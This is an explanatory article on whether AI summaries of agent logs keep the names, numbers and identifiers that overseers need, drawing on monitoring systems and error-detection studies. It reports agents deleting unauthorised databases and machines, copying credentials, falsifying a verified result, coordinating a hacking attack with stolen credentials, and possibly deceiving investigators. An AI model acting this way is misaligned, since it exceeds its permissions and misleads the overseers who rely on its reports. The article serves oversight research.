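# Checking that AI summaries keep the names, numbers and identifiers overseers need

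## How AI summaries are used in oversight

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send email and move money. The software around it logs every step. An overseer is a person or an AI monitor who judges the agent's behaviour. Many overseers read a summary instead of the full log. Usually another model wrote the summary, but sometimes the agent wrote it itself. What the overseer does next (nothing, an investigation, a ban) then depends on whether the summary includes the right names, numbers and identifiers.

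Two kinds of check can catch a bad summary before anyone relies on it. A rule-based cross-check is a deterministic program that extracts names, numbers and identifiers from the summary and its source (the log, transcript or document it summarizes) and compares the two lists. A model-based judge is a trained classifier or language model that reads both texts and rates the summary. Researchers have tested both mostly on summaries of news, meetings and clinical notes, so the results only partly apply to agent logs.

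### Why overseers read summaries

The most obvious reason to use AI summaries in oversight is the volume of text. When the UK AI Security Institute tested nine models on 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts each, it produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. Staff read a sample of the failures by hand, ran keyword searches, and had another language model label messages in a subset. Reading the transcripts revealed that in about 30% of its attempts, one model had done little except refuse repeatedly for some 800 messages. Nobody could have learned this from its pass rate. Other investigators have had AI do the reading. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents did much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts.

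Long records are also a problem for AI monitors, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and every token (a word or piece of a word) costs money. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built a monitor that examines each action of a computer-using agent before the agent carries it out. The agent's raw history is a long series of screenshots and clicks, which is expensive to process and hard to interpret with current models. So after every action, a summariser compares the screen before and after and writes a short description of what changed. The monitor reads these descriptions instead of the old screenshots.

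Checking a summary can take far less reading than checking the full log. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that wants to check stored logs against a newly written rule, such as that no agent may email an address the user never mentioned. One model writes a factual record of each log, called a ledger, before it has seen any rule. A second model then checks each rule against the ledger alone. On logs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden side task, one such check required reading about 2,100 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for the log.

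Some monitors read everything. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI uses a model to review its internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and pass suspicious cases to people.

Privacy is the remaining reason for using summaries. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, monitors its products for misuse. They write that people could in theory review the conversations that no classifier has flagged, but that this raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern deployments. With summaries, reviewers open fewer conversations. The summaries are just as sensitive as the original text, and Anthropic keeps them under the same access controls. Removing the identifiers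 would protect users better, but reviewers would no longer know whose account did what.

At least one monitoring tool deliberately strips names, numbers and identifiers from its summaries. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses a prompt that reduces each agent action to two lines of about ten words, saying what the agent did and why. The prompt leaves out details specific to the codebase so that the same behaviour in two projects yields nearly the same summary. This helps in searching for odd kinds of behaviour, but anyone who needs to know which file the agent deleted has to go back to the log.

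Agents also report on their own work. According to *MCAIR* (2026), users increasingly read these final reports rather than the full record, although the reports can misstate what the agent did. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), retells a case from inside Anthropic in which researchers were following a group of agents through scores, finished datasets and summaries. One agent decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote this down in a notebook the agents shared, and others then stopped looking too. The scores stayed normal, and three days passed before somebody wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook.

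### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) is an earlier example of summarising summaries in oversight research. It aimed to let people train and judge a model on a task too long for them to check directly, in this case summarising whole novels. A program cut each book into chunks, a version of GPT-3 summarised each chunk, and the same model then repeatedly summarised the joined summaries until one short text was left. Raters could judge each step without having read the book, and anyone with the whole tree of summaries could trace an individual fact back to the original passage. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average they were well below human-written summaries. Errors in lower-level summaries compounded at higher levels, and details scattered through a book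 were lost because none was important enough on its own to include in a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character to dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

Anthropic adapted the idea when it released "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, in October 2024. Harm from this feature may be visible only across many interactions. A user who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier that scores one interaction at a time cannot distinguish the two.

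In the system's first stage, a model reads one interaction, meaning the user's prompt and Claude's output, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens, with fixed fields for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic has not published the exact summarisation prompt, to make the summariser harder to attack.

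Several hundred interaction summaries fit into one context window. The model reads them together, typically all from a single user, and writes a usage summary that describes the kinds of use and the harm they might do, citing representative interactions. The prompt also defines harm tiers, with examples of each, and the model assigns a tier that determines which cases go to a person. The model is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions do not cover, which led the system to flag attempts to buy explosive precursors, a use nobody had listed.

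In the last step, a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The cited prompts let the reviewer confirm the model's inference, and the random sample gives some protection against unrepresentative citations.

That protection has a gap because the reviewer opens the originals only after the summary looks bad. If the model left out the one damning detail, the usage summary looks harmless and nobody samples the originals. Sumers and colleagues scored the harm tiers for precision (how many flagged users were really violating the rules) and recall (how many violators the tiers caught), but against judgements that reviewers had reached through this same process.

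### What the quality ratings measured

Every stage above the first depends on the interaction summaries, so Safeguards staff compared a sample of them with the original prompts and outputs. They asked whether each summary was accurate (free from made-up content) and complete (capturing all important aspects). Raters answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy, which Sumers and colleagues consider sufficient for deciding whether the use was harmful, and judged 98% sufficiently complete. The summariser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

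These are good ratings for the job the summaries had to do. A reviewer can recognise a spam campaign from a summary with one wrong account number, and a rater could fairly call that summary "Mostly" accurate. But an overseer could not use it to look up the account. The ratings don't measure how many names, amounts or identifiers the summaries reproduced correctly.

The sample was also deliberately varied and included Anthropic's own staged attacks, so neither percentage is an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. If 4% of interaction summaries were inaccurate and 2% incomplete, a usage summary built on 300 of them would draw on about twelve inaccurate ones and six incomplete ones. Whether this does any damage depends on which summaries are flawed. Sumers and colleagues concede that usage summaries are harder to rate because they contain more abstract inferences, and say only that they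 were highly reliable in practice.

### An invented example and the terms for its errors

The following log and its two summaries are invented. They are short enough to check by eye and contain the errors that the checks have to find.

> 02:14 M. Osei asks agent deploy-7 to delete databases orders-test-1 and orders-test-2.  
> 02:16 deploy-7 deletes orders-test-1, cannot find orders-test-2, and deletes orders-prod-2.  
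> 02:19 deploy-7 copies 4,180 customer records to ext-share-09.  
> 02:31 deploy-7 opens ticket INC-5521, listing M. Osei as approver.

**Summary A:** "deploy-7 deleted two databases at M. Osei's request and opened ticket INC-5512."

Summary B reads, "M. Osei deleted orders-test-1 and orders-prod-2 after failing to find orders-test-2, then copied 4,180 customer records to ext-share-09; deploy-7 approved it in ticket INC-5521."

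An overseer who reads Summary A would think the agent had done routine housekeeping by making two requested deletions and filing a ticket. The summary doesn't indicate that one of the databases was in production or that customer data was moved, and an overseer who looked up the ticket number would find the wrong record or none. Summary B would make the overseer suspect the wrong party. It reads as though an employee destroyed a production database and took customer records while the agent only signed the paperwork, so the overseer would suspend M. Osei's account and leave deploy-7 running.

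| In the log | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| M. Osei asks for two deletions; deploy-7 lists Osei as approver | Osei requested both deletions | Osei made the deletions and the copy |
| deploy-7 deletes, copies and opens the ticket | deploy-7 deleted and opened a ticket; no copy | deploy-7 only approved |
| orders-prod-2, which nobody asked to delete | Missing | Present, with the wrong actor |
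| 4,180 customer records, to ext-share-09 | Missing | Present, with the wrong actor |
| INC-5521 | Missing; INC-5512 in its place | Present, with deploy-7 as approver |

An *entity* is a specific value that somebody can look up: a person, account, file, host, identifier, amount, date or place. A *required entity* is one that must appear in the summary because losing it could change the overseer's decision. In this log, orders-prod-2 is required, but the minute the ticket opened probably is not. A *dropped entity* is a required entity that is in the source but missing from the summary, like ext-share-09 in Summary A. An *invented entity* is in the summary but nowhere in the source, like INC-5512, which has two digits swapped. A *misattributed entity* is in both texts, but the summary gives it the wrong role, action or value. For example, every name and number in Summary B matches the log,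 but the roles of M. Osei and deploy-7 are swapped.

Summary A also contains a milder misattribution. The two databases that deploy-7 deleted were not the two whose deletion M. Osei requested.

A summary as a whole can be judged on *faithfulness*, which means that the source supports every statement in it, and *coverage*, which means that it includes what matters in the source. Anthropic's raters judged roughly these two qualities under the names accuracy and completeness. Summary B does well on coverage but badly on faithfulness. Summary A does badly on both. Correcting its ticket number and its claim about the request would make it faithful, but it would still omit the copied records.

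A check's *detection rate* is the share of flawed summaries it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound summaries it flags. If it flags 80 of 100 flawed summaries and 10 of 100 sound ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Many checks produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, so both rates depend on the threshold the user sets. *AUROC* (often just AUC) measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that the check scores a random flawed summary as worse than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

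Models with similar AUROCs can differ widely in how many breaches they catch at a given false-alarm limit. Nagarajan and colleagues had a smaller and a larger model read full SHADE-Arena logs and look for breaches of rules that combine several facts. The models' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.706 and 0.713, but with false alarms held to at most 10%, the larger model caught 45% of the breaches and the smaller one 6%.

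### Automated measures of summary quality

Sumers and colleagues wrote at the end of their post that their current focus was automated measures of summary quality. Anthropic appears to have published no follow-up on them. Commercial tools exist for other settings. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation metrics* documents a service for customer conversations that splits a summary into separate points, marks each as accurate or not with a justification, and rates completeness. A point such as "the customer wants to cancel" is very different from a server name in an agent log.

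An audit by Nagarajan and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether summaries of AI logs keep names, numbers and identifiers. They took 611 successful agent actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file, and checked whether that identifier appeared in the same ledger entry as its action. It did in 71% of cases when the ledger was written as detailed chronological prose. In ledgers with seven fixed sections, the rate was 30%, or 57% after the researchers trained the writer on examples. One fixed-section ledger combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to apply a spending rule. The writers were 12-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and a stronger model might well do better.

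A summary that loses such details can still be more useful than the full log. On the rule against emailing addresses the user never mentioned, a model reached an AUROC of 0.840 when reading the prose ledger and 0.591 when reading the full log, presumably because the relevant facts were easier to find in the ledger. On logs of agents operating a computer, the ledger gave a worse result than the log (0.770 against 0.896) because it left out file contents and command outputs that contained the evidence. Ledgers from a telecom help desk, where customers and agents both use tools, often omitted who took an action. This is a weaker form of Summary B's error, which was to name the wrong actor, but it still led the model reading the ledgers to wrongly accuse the agent.

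False approvals also occur in practice. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves so they can continue when their context window fills up. A rule-based program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers checked them against a record of who had permitted what. On fresh test tasks, the readers confirmed a false claim of permission in 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These rates are lower bounds if the readers were right, because they saw only flagged summaries. The program alone would have been unreliable, since the readers upheld only 39 of its 289 flags for false permission across three sets of runs.

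In one case, Ben Mehta approved a renaming and then withdrew his approval. The agent named him correctly in its note but wrote that he had approved the renaming with a condition. The agent that continued from the note went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler. Over 120 runs from summaries with false permissions, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, though Chu pooled those runs after the fact and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. A human overseer can usually check a note against the original history if something prompts them to, but the agents in these trials had lost that history.

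## How often readers catch errors in a summary

A separate check costs money and delays the overseer, so it is worth having only if readers miss errors on their own. In several experiments, researchers planted errors in summaries, draft messages or suggestions, gave them to people or AI models, and counted how many errors these readers failed to catch. None of the experiments used agent logs. One recent investigation relied on AI summaries of agent logs, and the investigators described what went wrong but could not count the errors they missed.

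### AI readers who see only the summary

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a task much like monitoring from summaries. Each model had to summarise three named documents for a user and could call a sub-agent, a second model that reads a document and reports back. Each call returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The 45 documents were 15 well-known papers, 15 papers published after the models' training data ended, and 15 nineteenth-century novels.

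The researchers corrupted each summary either by replacing a main claim with a false one or by adding a false claim and keeping the true ones. With a claim replaced, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, described a design built on convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. On average, the models repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases when it replaced a true one and in 27.3% when it was added. For replaced claims, the rate ranged from 22.5% to 61.4% across models.

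A model that did not repeat the false claim may not have detected it, because it could have dropped that sentence while condensing three summaries into one answer. So the models caught a replaced claim and acted on it at most 60% of the time, and probably less.

Yang and colleagues had each model summarise the documents three times without the sub-agent and picked out the claims it got right at least twice. The models still repeated the false version of these claims in 26.8% of cases when it replaced the true claim and in 19.9% when it was an addition. The researchers call this share the override rate.

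The models caught errors much more often when they knew the document. They missed replaced claims in 24% of cases for the well-known papers, 41% for the novels and 55% for the new papers. Like a model reading about a new paper, an overseer reading about what an agent did last night has no memory to compare the summary against. The planted errors were also larger than many that matter in a log, because the researchers required every replacement to change more than a number. The wrong ticket number in Summary A would not have qualified, and nobody who reads only that summary could notice it.

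Models relied on the summary almost completely when they needed it to answer a question. In a further test, seven models answered four-choice questions about long texts using a reading report of eight to ten sentences. With correct reports, they got 99.2% right. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence to support a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time. The override rate, measured on questions the models had answered correctly without the report, was 91.9%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models scored only 40% without the report and guessing would give 25%.

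### Doubts that appear only in the reasoning

A model can also notice a problem and pass the error on anyway. Yang and colleagues measured this only for two other tools, web search and code execution, so it is unclear how often it happens with summaries. They looked at cases where two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave a corrupted calculation as their answer. One model's written reasoning included some mention of a conflict in 88% of these cases and the correct value in 73%. For the other model, the figures were 96% and 64%. The conflict figures overstate how often the models spotted the corruption, because complaints about rounding or formatting also counted.

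The models told the user hardly any of this. Across both tools and all the models, 4.2% of the answers that contained corrupted content came with a warning. Without Muse, the one model that often gave warnings in the search test, the figure was 1.5%. If AI monitors behave the same way with summaries, it would help overseers to read a monitor's reasoning as well as its verdict.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models. The table shows the average results for summaries with a replaced claim and for correct summaries, which served as a control.

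| Added instruction | Repeated the false claim | Accuracy when the summary was correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare the summary with prior knowledge | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Verify conflicts through more tool calls | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 38.0% | 66.4% |

Comparing with prior knowledge helped most, but it also made the models distrust correct summaries. The comparison would help less with logs, where the reader has little prior knowledge. The researchers prefer the instruction to verify, which reduced errors for all three tools with almost no loss of accuracy. For summaries, though, the whole improvement came from two of the six models, and the other four got slightly worse on average. This is probably because the models had nothing to verify against, since a second call to the sub-agent about the same document returned the same stored text.

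The 14 models were mostly small or mid-sized, and larger models generally resisted better. But four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) still adopted the planted answer about half the time on a subset of the web-search questions. Yang and colleagues did not test those four on summaries.

### Physicians and radiologists

People also let many errors through, even in their own field. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether the physician's edits removed it.

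On average, a physician missed two thirds of the four flawed drafts. Each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of objective errors and roughly the same share of omissions. Model-based judges are much worse at catching omissions than other errors. The physicians' rates are rough because they are based on four flawed drafts in total, so one unusually subtle draft could have changed either rate substantially.

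These physicians were editing replies, which is a different task from reading a summary to decide whether to investigate. But the drafts were short and the subject was familiar, so an overseer who reads many summaries of unfamiliar technical work probably has a harder job.

Readers can miss an error even when they have the original in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell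 from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The radiologists were swayed even though they had the image in front of them the whole time. An overseer who opens the log after reading the summary, as Anthropic's reviewers do with cited interactions, could be swayed in the same way, especially if earlier summaries have been reliable. But checking whether a ticket number matches the log doesn't take the judgement that rating a mammogram does, so the drop in the experiment is a poor guide to how often an overseer would misread an identifier. It is more relevant to questions that do take judgement, such as whether an action was suspicious.

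In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient charts, which they used in everyday clinical work. Most of the feedback was positive. Where the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than made-up content. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", the kind of error that could change treatment.

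Comments like these include only the errors that somebody noticed. A physician has to know the patient or read the chart to notice that a fact is missing, just as an overseer has to read the log.

### Critiques written by a model

A second model can point out possible errors to readers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, as a way to help people judge work that is too difficult to evaluate unaided. They trained models to criticise summaries that each covered one aspect of a short story or article, such as its setting. Then they asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Reviewers worked unaided in half the reviews, and in the other half they also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit any of them.

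The writers of some summaries deliberately included a hard-to-detect flaw and recorded what it was, so they could later check whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with critiques. They had access to the full passage and had been asked to take as long as they needed to find all the possible flaws at least 90% of the time.

With the critiques, reviewers also found a flaw in 78% of ordinary summaries written by the model, compared with 54% without them. The gain does not seem to come from reviewers accepting bad suggestions among the eight they saw. On the trap summaries, the writers judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers to be valid, compared with 73% from unaided ones. Reviews took only slightly longer with assistance. Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions, and the gain in factual errors found was smaller.

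Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to identify the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A warning that doesn't identify the flaw is still of some use if the overseer can go back to the source, but the overseer then has to find the error.

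Today's models are far better at finding errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems tended to miss different errors. All seven errors that no system caught were places where Litvak had deleted information.

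Litvak did not count false alarms, so these figures do not show how much useless criticism a human reader would have to sort through. The systems also reviewed the papers without a second text to compare them against. Still, a model told to look for errors can find many of them, whereas Yang and colleagues' models were working on another task and repeated what they had been given.

### METR's delegated investigation

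In METR's August 2026 investigation, people had to depend on AI to read real agent logs. The previous month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often directing sub-agents of their own.

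Much of the work was searching for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. For each kind, the model went through every transcript one context window at a time. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of others, looked up some of the surrounding transcript, and wrote a report. The investigators worked mainly from these reports and from passages the agents had selected. The searches produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of it.

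METR calls the analysis agents "often-unreliable" and expects that some of their errors remain undiscovered. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but nobody could have read this much material by hand in the time available.

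More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents in the attack had approved it. Such an account could mislead an overseer even if every name and identifier in it were right. The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

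They tried to spot-check the agents' work by hand, but the messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and the reports were often hard to follow. For many of the incidents they described, they could not read enough of the transcript to verify what had happened, so they had to defer substantially to the agents.

Checking was much easier when the investigators had an exact value to compare. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the analysis agents helped estimate them from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. To test the method, the investigators withheld known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Over about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. They had no equivalent test for whether an account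 of an agent's motives was fair.

Some of the transcripts also contained false tool outputs, which an early search for deception had missed, so a summary can match its log even when the log is false.

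## Which entities matter most to an overseer

A summary can safely omit most of the values in a log. An agent's log may hold thousands of file paths, process numbers and timestamps, and a summary that kept them all would be nearly as long as the log. So anyone checking a summary for dropped entities first has to decide which ones it needed to keep.

### The decision test

The definition of a required entity also works as a test. A reviewer can remove the entity from a correct summary and ask whether the overseer would do anything differently, then ask again with a plausible wrong value in its place. The answers can differ. For example, an overseer who finds no ticket number can search for it, while one who gets a wrong number may open somebody else's ticket and conclude that nothing happened.

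The test for whether an entity matters has to cover every step the overseer might take, including repairs and further inquiries. In the invented log, deploy-7 deleted a production database and also copied customer records to ext-share-09. Either act would justify suspension, so an overseer who knew of only one would still suspend the agent. A test limited to suspension would therefore let a summary omit the names of both the database and the share. But the overseer also needs those names to restore the database and find out who can read the share.

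*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to grade errors in AI-written clinical notes. An error is critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence.

Which entities matter also depends on who is reading. The chart-summary tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* used one fixed prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things. The researchers think this caused some of the tool's omissions. Likewise, a fraud investigator needs accounts and amounts, while someone containing a security breach needs hosts and credentials.

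### Three machines the user never named

Sometimes the names alone reveal a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its report on the risks and testing of those models, reproduces three summaries that OpenAI's monitor wrote of internal coding sessions. In one session, a user authorised the deletion of remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software) named 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees (working copies of code). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

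The monitor's summary names both the virtual machines the user authorised the agent to remove and the ones the agent cleaned up. If it had said only that the user authorised the removal of three machines and the agent cleaned up three, both counts would have been right, but the overseer couldn't have detected the violation. If it had named only the machines the agent cleaned up, 5, 6 and 7, an overseer who didn't know which machines the user had authorised would have had nothing to compare them with. The summary also identifies machine 6 as the one where work may be missing, so the overseer knows where to start repairs.

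OpenAI's severity scale for such cases depends on the same comparison. Level 3 out of 4 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking the user and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Either could be ordinary work if somebody had approved it.

Some violations do not change any names, numbers or identifiers. In another of the published summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although it knew this was false. A list of required names and numbers would not help an overseer notice the false claim.

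### Ranking the kinds of entity

The ranking below applies the decision test to the kinds of entity common in agent logs. It is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it depends on the agent's job. For an agent that pays invoices, amounts would move close to the top.

| Rank | Kind of entity | What the overseer could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targets of actions, together with the authorised targets | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |
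| 2 | Actors and approvers | Whom to stop or question |
| 3 | Recipients | Where data or money went |
| 4 | Credentials | What else the agent could reach, and what to revoke |
| 5 | Identifiers that link to evidence | Which record to open |
| 6 | Amounts | How serious the incident is |
| 7 | Times | The order of events |

Targets come first because they can determine whether there was a violation, as with the virtual machines. Targets and authorised targets count as one kind of entity because neither is much use without the other.

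Actors come next because an error like Summary B's would get the wrong party suspended. Approvers belong with actors, and their approval has to be current. Ben Mehta, for example, withdrew his. Clinical summarisers have also treated withdrawn statements as current. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two of the three products recorded the splint as applied.

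Recipients would rank higher if every log contained a transfer, because nobody can reliably recall data that has left the organisation, whereas a backup can restore a deleted database.

Credentials matter because they extend what an agent can do next. In the remaining case from the system card, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. The model searched hidden credential caches, copied a file called access_tokens.json and two cache files to another machine, and relaunched the job. The user had not authorised this. A summary that said "Fixed a file-access error and relaunched the job" would be true but would leave out the use of credentials. A summary should give the credential's file name or key identifier, but never the secret itself.

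Ticket numbers and other links to evidence arguably matter most, since an overseer who opens the right record can recover everything else. But overseers will open it only if the summary gives them a reason to, and Summary A, which describes routine housekeeping, does not.

Small errors in amounts and times usually don't matter. Reporting 4,180 copied records as 4,200 changes nothing, but whether the number is 4,180 or 4 determines if the company has to warn its customers. A small error matters when the amount is close to a limit set by a rule. The order of events usually matters more than their exact times. In the invented log, deploy-7 deleted the production database and 15 minutes later opened the ticket listing M. Osei as approver, which a summary could convey without giving any clock times.

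### Why a single mention can matter most

Routine work fills a log with the same few names, while a violation may take up only one line. In the invented log, deploy-7 appears four times, and M. Osei and the two test databases appear twice each. Summary A omits all four values that appear only once: orders-prod-2, 4,180, ext-share-09 and INC-5521.

The example above is made up, but experiments with long AI sessions point the same way. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), like Chu, studied summaries that replace an agent's history. They inserted user instructions, such as an order not to delete emails before the user confirms, into histories of mostly about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of these instructions. An instruction was more likely to survive if the user repeated it or gave it late in the session, and less likely if the history was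 longer. In a separate trial, an agent was told not to delete emails without permission. It did so anyway in 30 of 100 sessions after its history had been summarised, and in none before. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had lost the instruction.

Summarisers are also better at keeping what a user wants than what the user forbids. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They also ran frontier models on a programming test with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, and about two were missing by the tenth. An overseer needs these limits to compare what an agent did with what it was authorised to do.

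The models wrote these summaries to help an agent continue its task. A summariser told to report to an overseer might keep more of the limits. But the underlying problem, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), is that what the summariser considers important may not be what the later reader needs, and the reader cannot tell from the summary alone that anything is missing.

The number of times a record mentions an entity is a poor guide to whether a summary should be required to include it. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of times a sentence recurs in a hospital record predicts whether clinicians include its content in their summary. The AUROC was 0.506, barely better than chance. In the complete clinical notes used in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, nearly half of the critical items appeared only once.

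### How often summaries omit and invent

Most of the available counts come from clinical summaries, and they differ on whether omissions or hallucinations are more common. Ten physicians who commented on 147 AI chart summaries reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. The tool, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, sometimes left out whole notes because it could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, far fewer than current models can.

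Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found omissions in 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and hallucinations in 42%. In 15 cases, the model had filled in a redacted part of the original note, for instance with the word "headache". Logs often have redacted passwords and keys, which a summariser could fill in the same way.

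In the largest of these studies, invented details outnumbered omissions. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from conversations, and collected 565 notes. One model proposed possible errors and picked out the important ones. Two reviewers, the same model and one from another company, then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. Of the 618 surviving findings, some of which describe the same error, 23% were omissions, 29% were invented details, and 33% were wrong versions of something in the conversation, such as a halved dose.

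The second-largest group of errors was invented patient identities. When the patient's name was inaudible or nobody had stated their sex, the scribes often made up the missing detail. One scribe gave a patient the name "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug. Unlike many deployed scribes, these had no patient records to draw on. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

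These figures depend heavily on the instructions given to the reviewers. A model told to refute any error it defensibly could, from a sample of 1,295 possible errors, upheld only 9.3% of them. The same model upheld 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Strict review dismisses suspected omissions more often than suspected inventions. The reviewers upheld 32% of suspected wrong doses or measurements and 25% of suspected fabrications, but only 6% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion. In the human audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors. Fixing a list of required entities before the review starts would make judging omissions much less subjective.

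None of these rates should be applied to agent logs. Logs are much longer than consultations, and summaries of longer histories tend to lose more. Logs also contain many arbitrary strings. The names of common diagnoses appear often in a summariser's training data, but a ticket number is new to it, and INC-5512 looks as plausible as INC-5521. However, a log usually spells out every name, so the summariser has no inaudible ones to fill in. The closest figures are still those from Nagarajan and colleagues' audit of ledgers.

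### Ways to build the required list

A written severity rubric turns the decision test into instructions, with a definition and examples for each grade. A person or model then uses it to grade every entity in the log. Graders agree with each other much more when they have such a rubric, and it can also cover entities that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that a person or model has to read the whole log.

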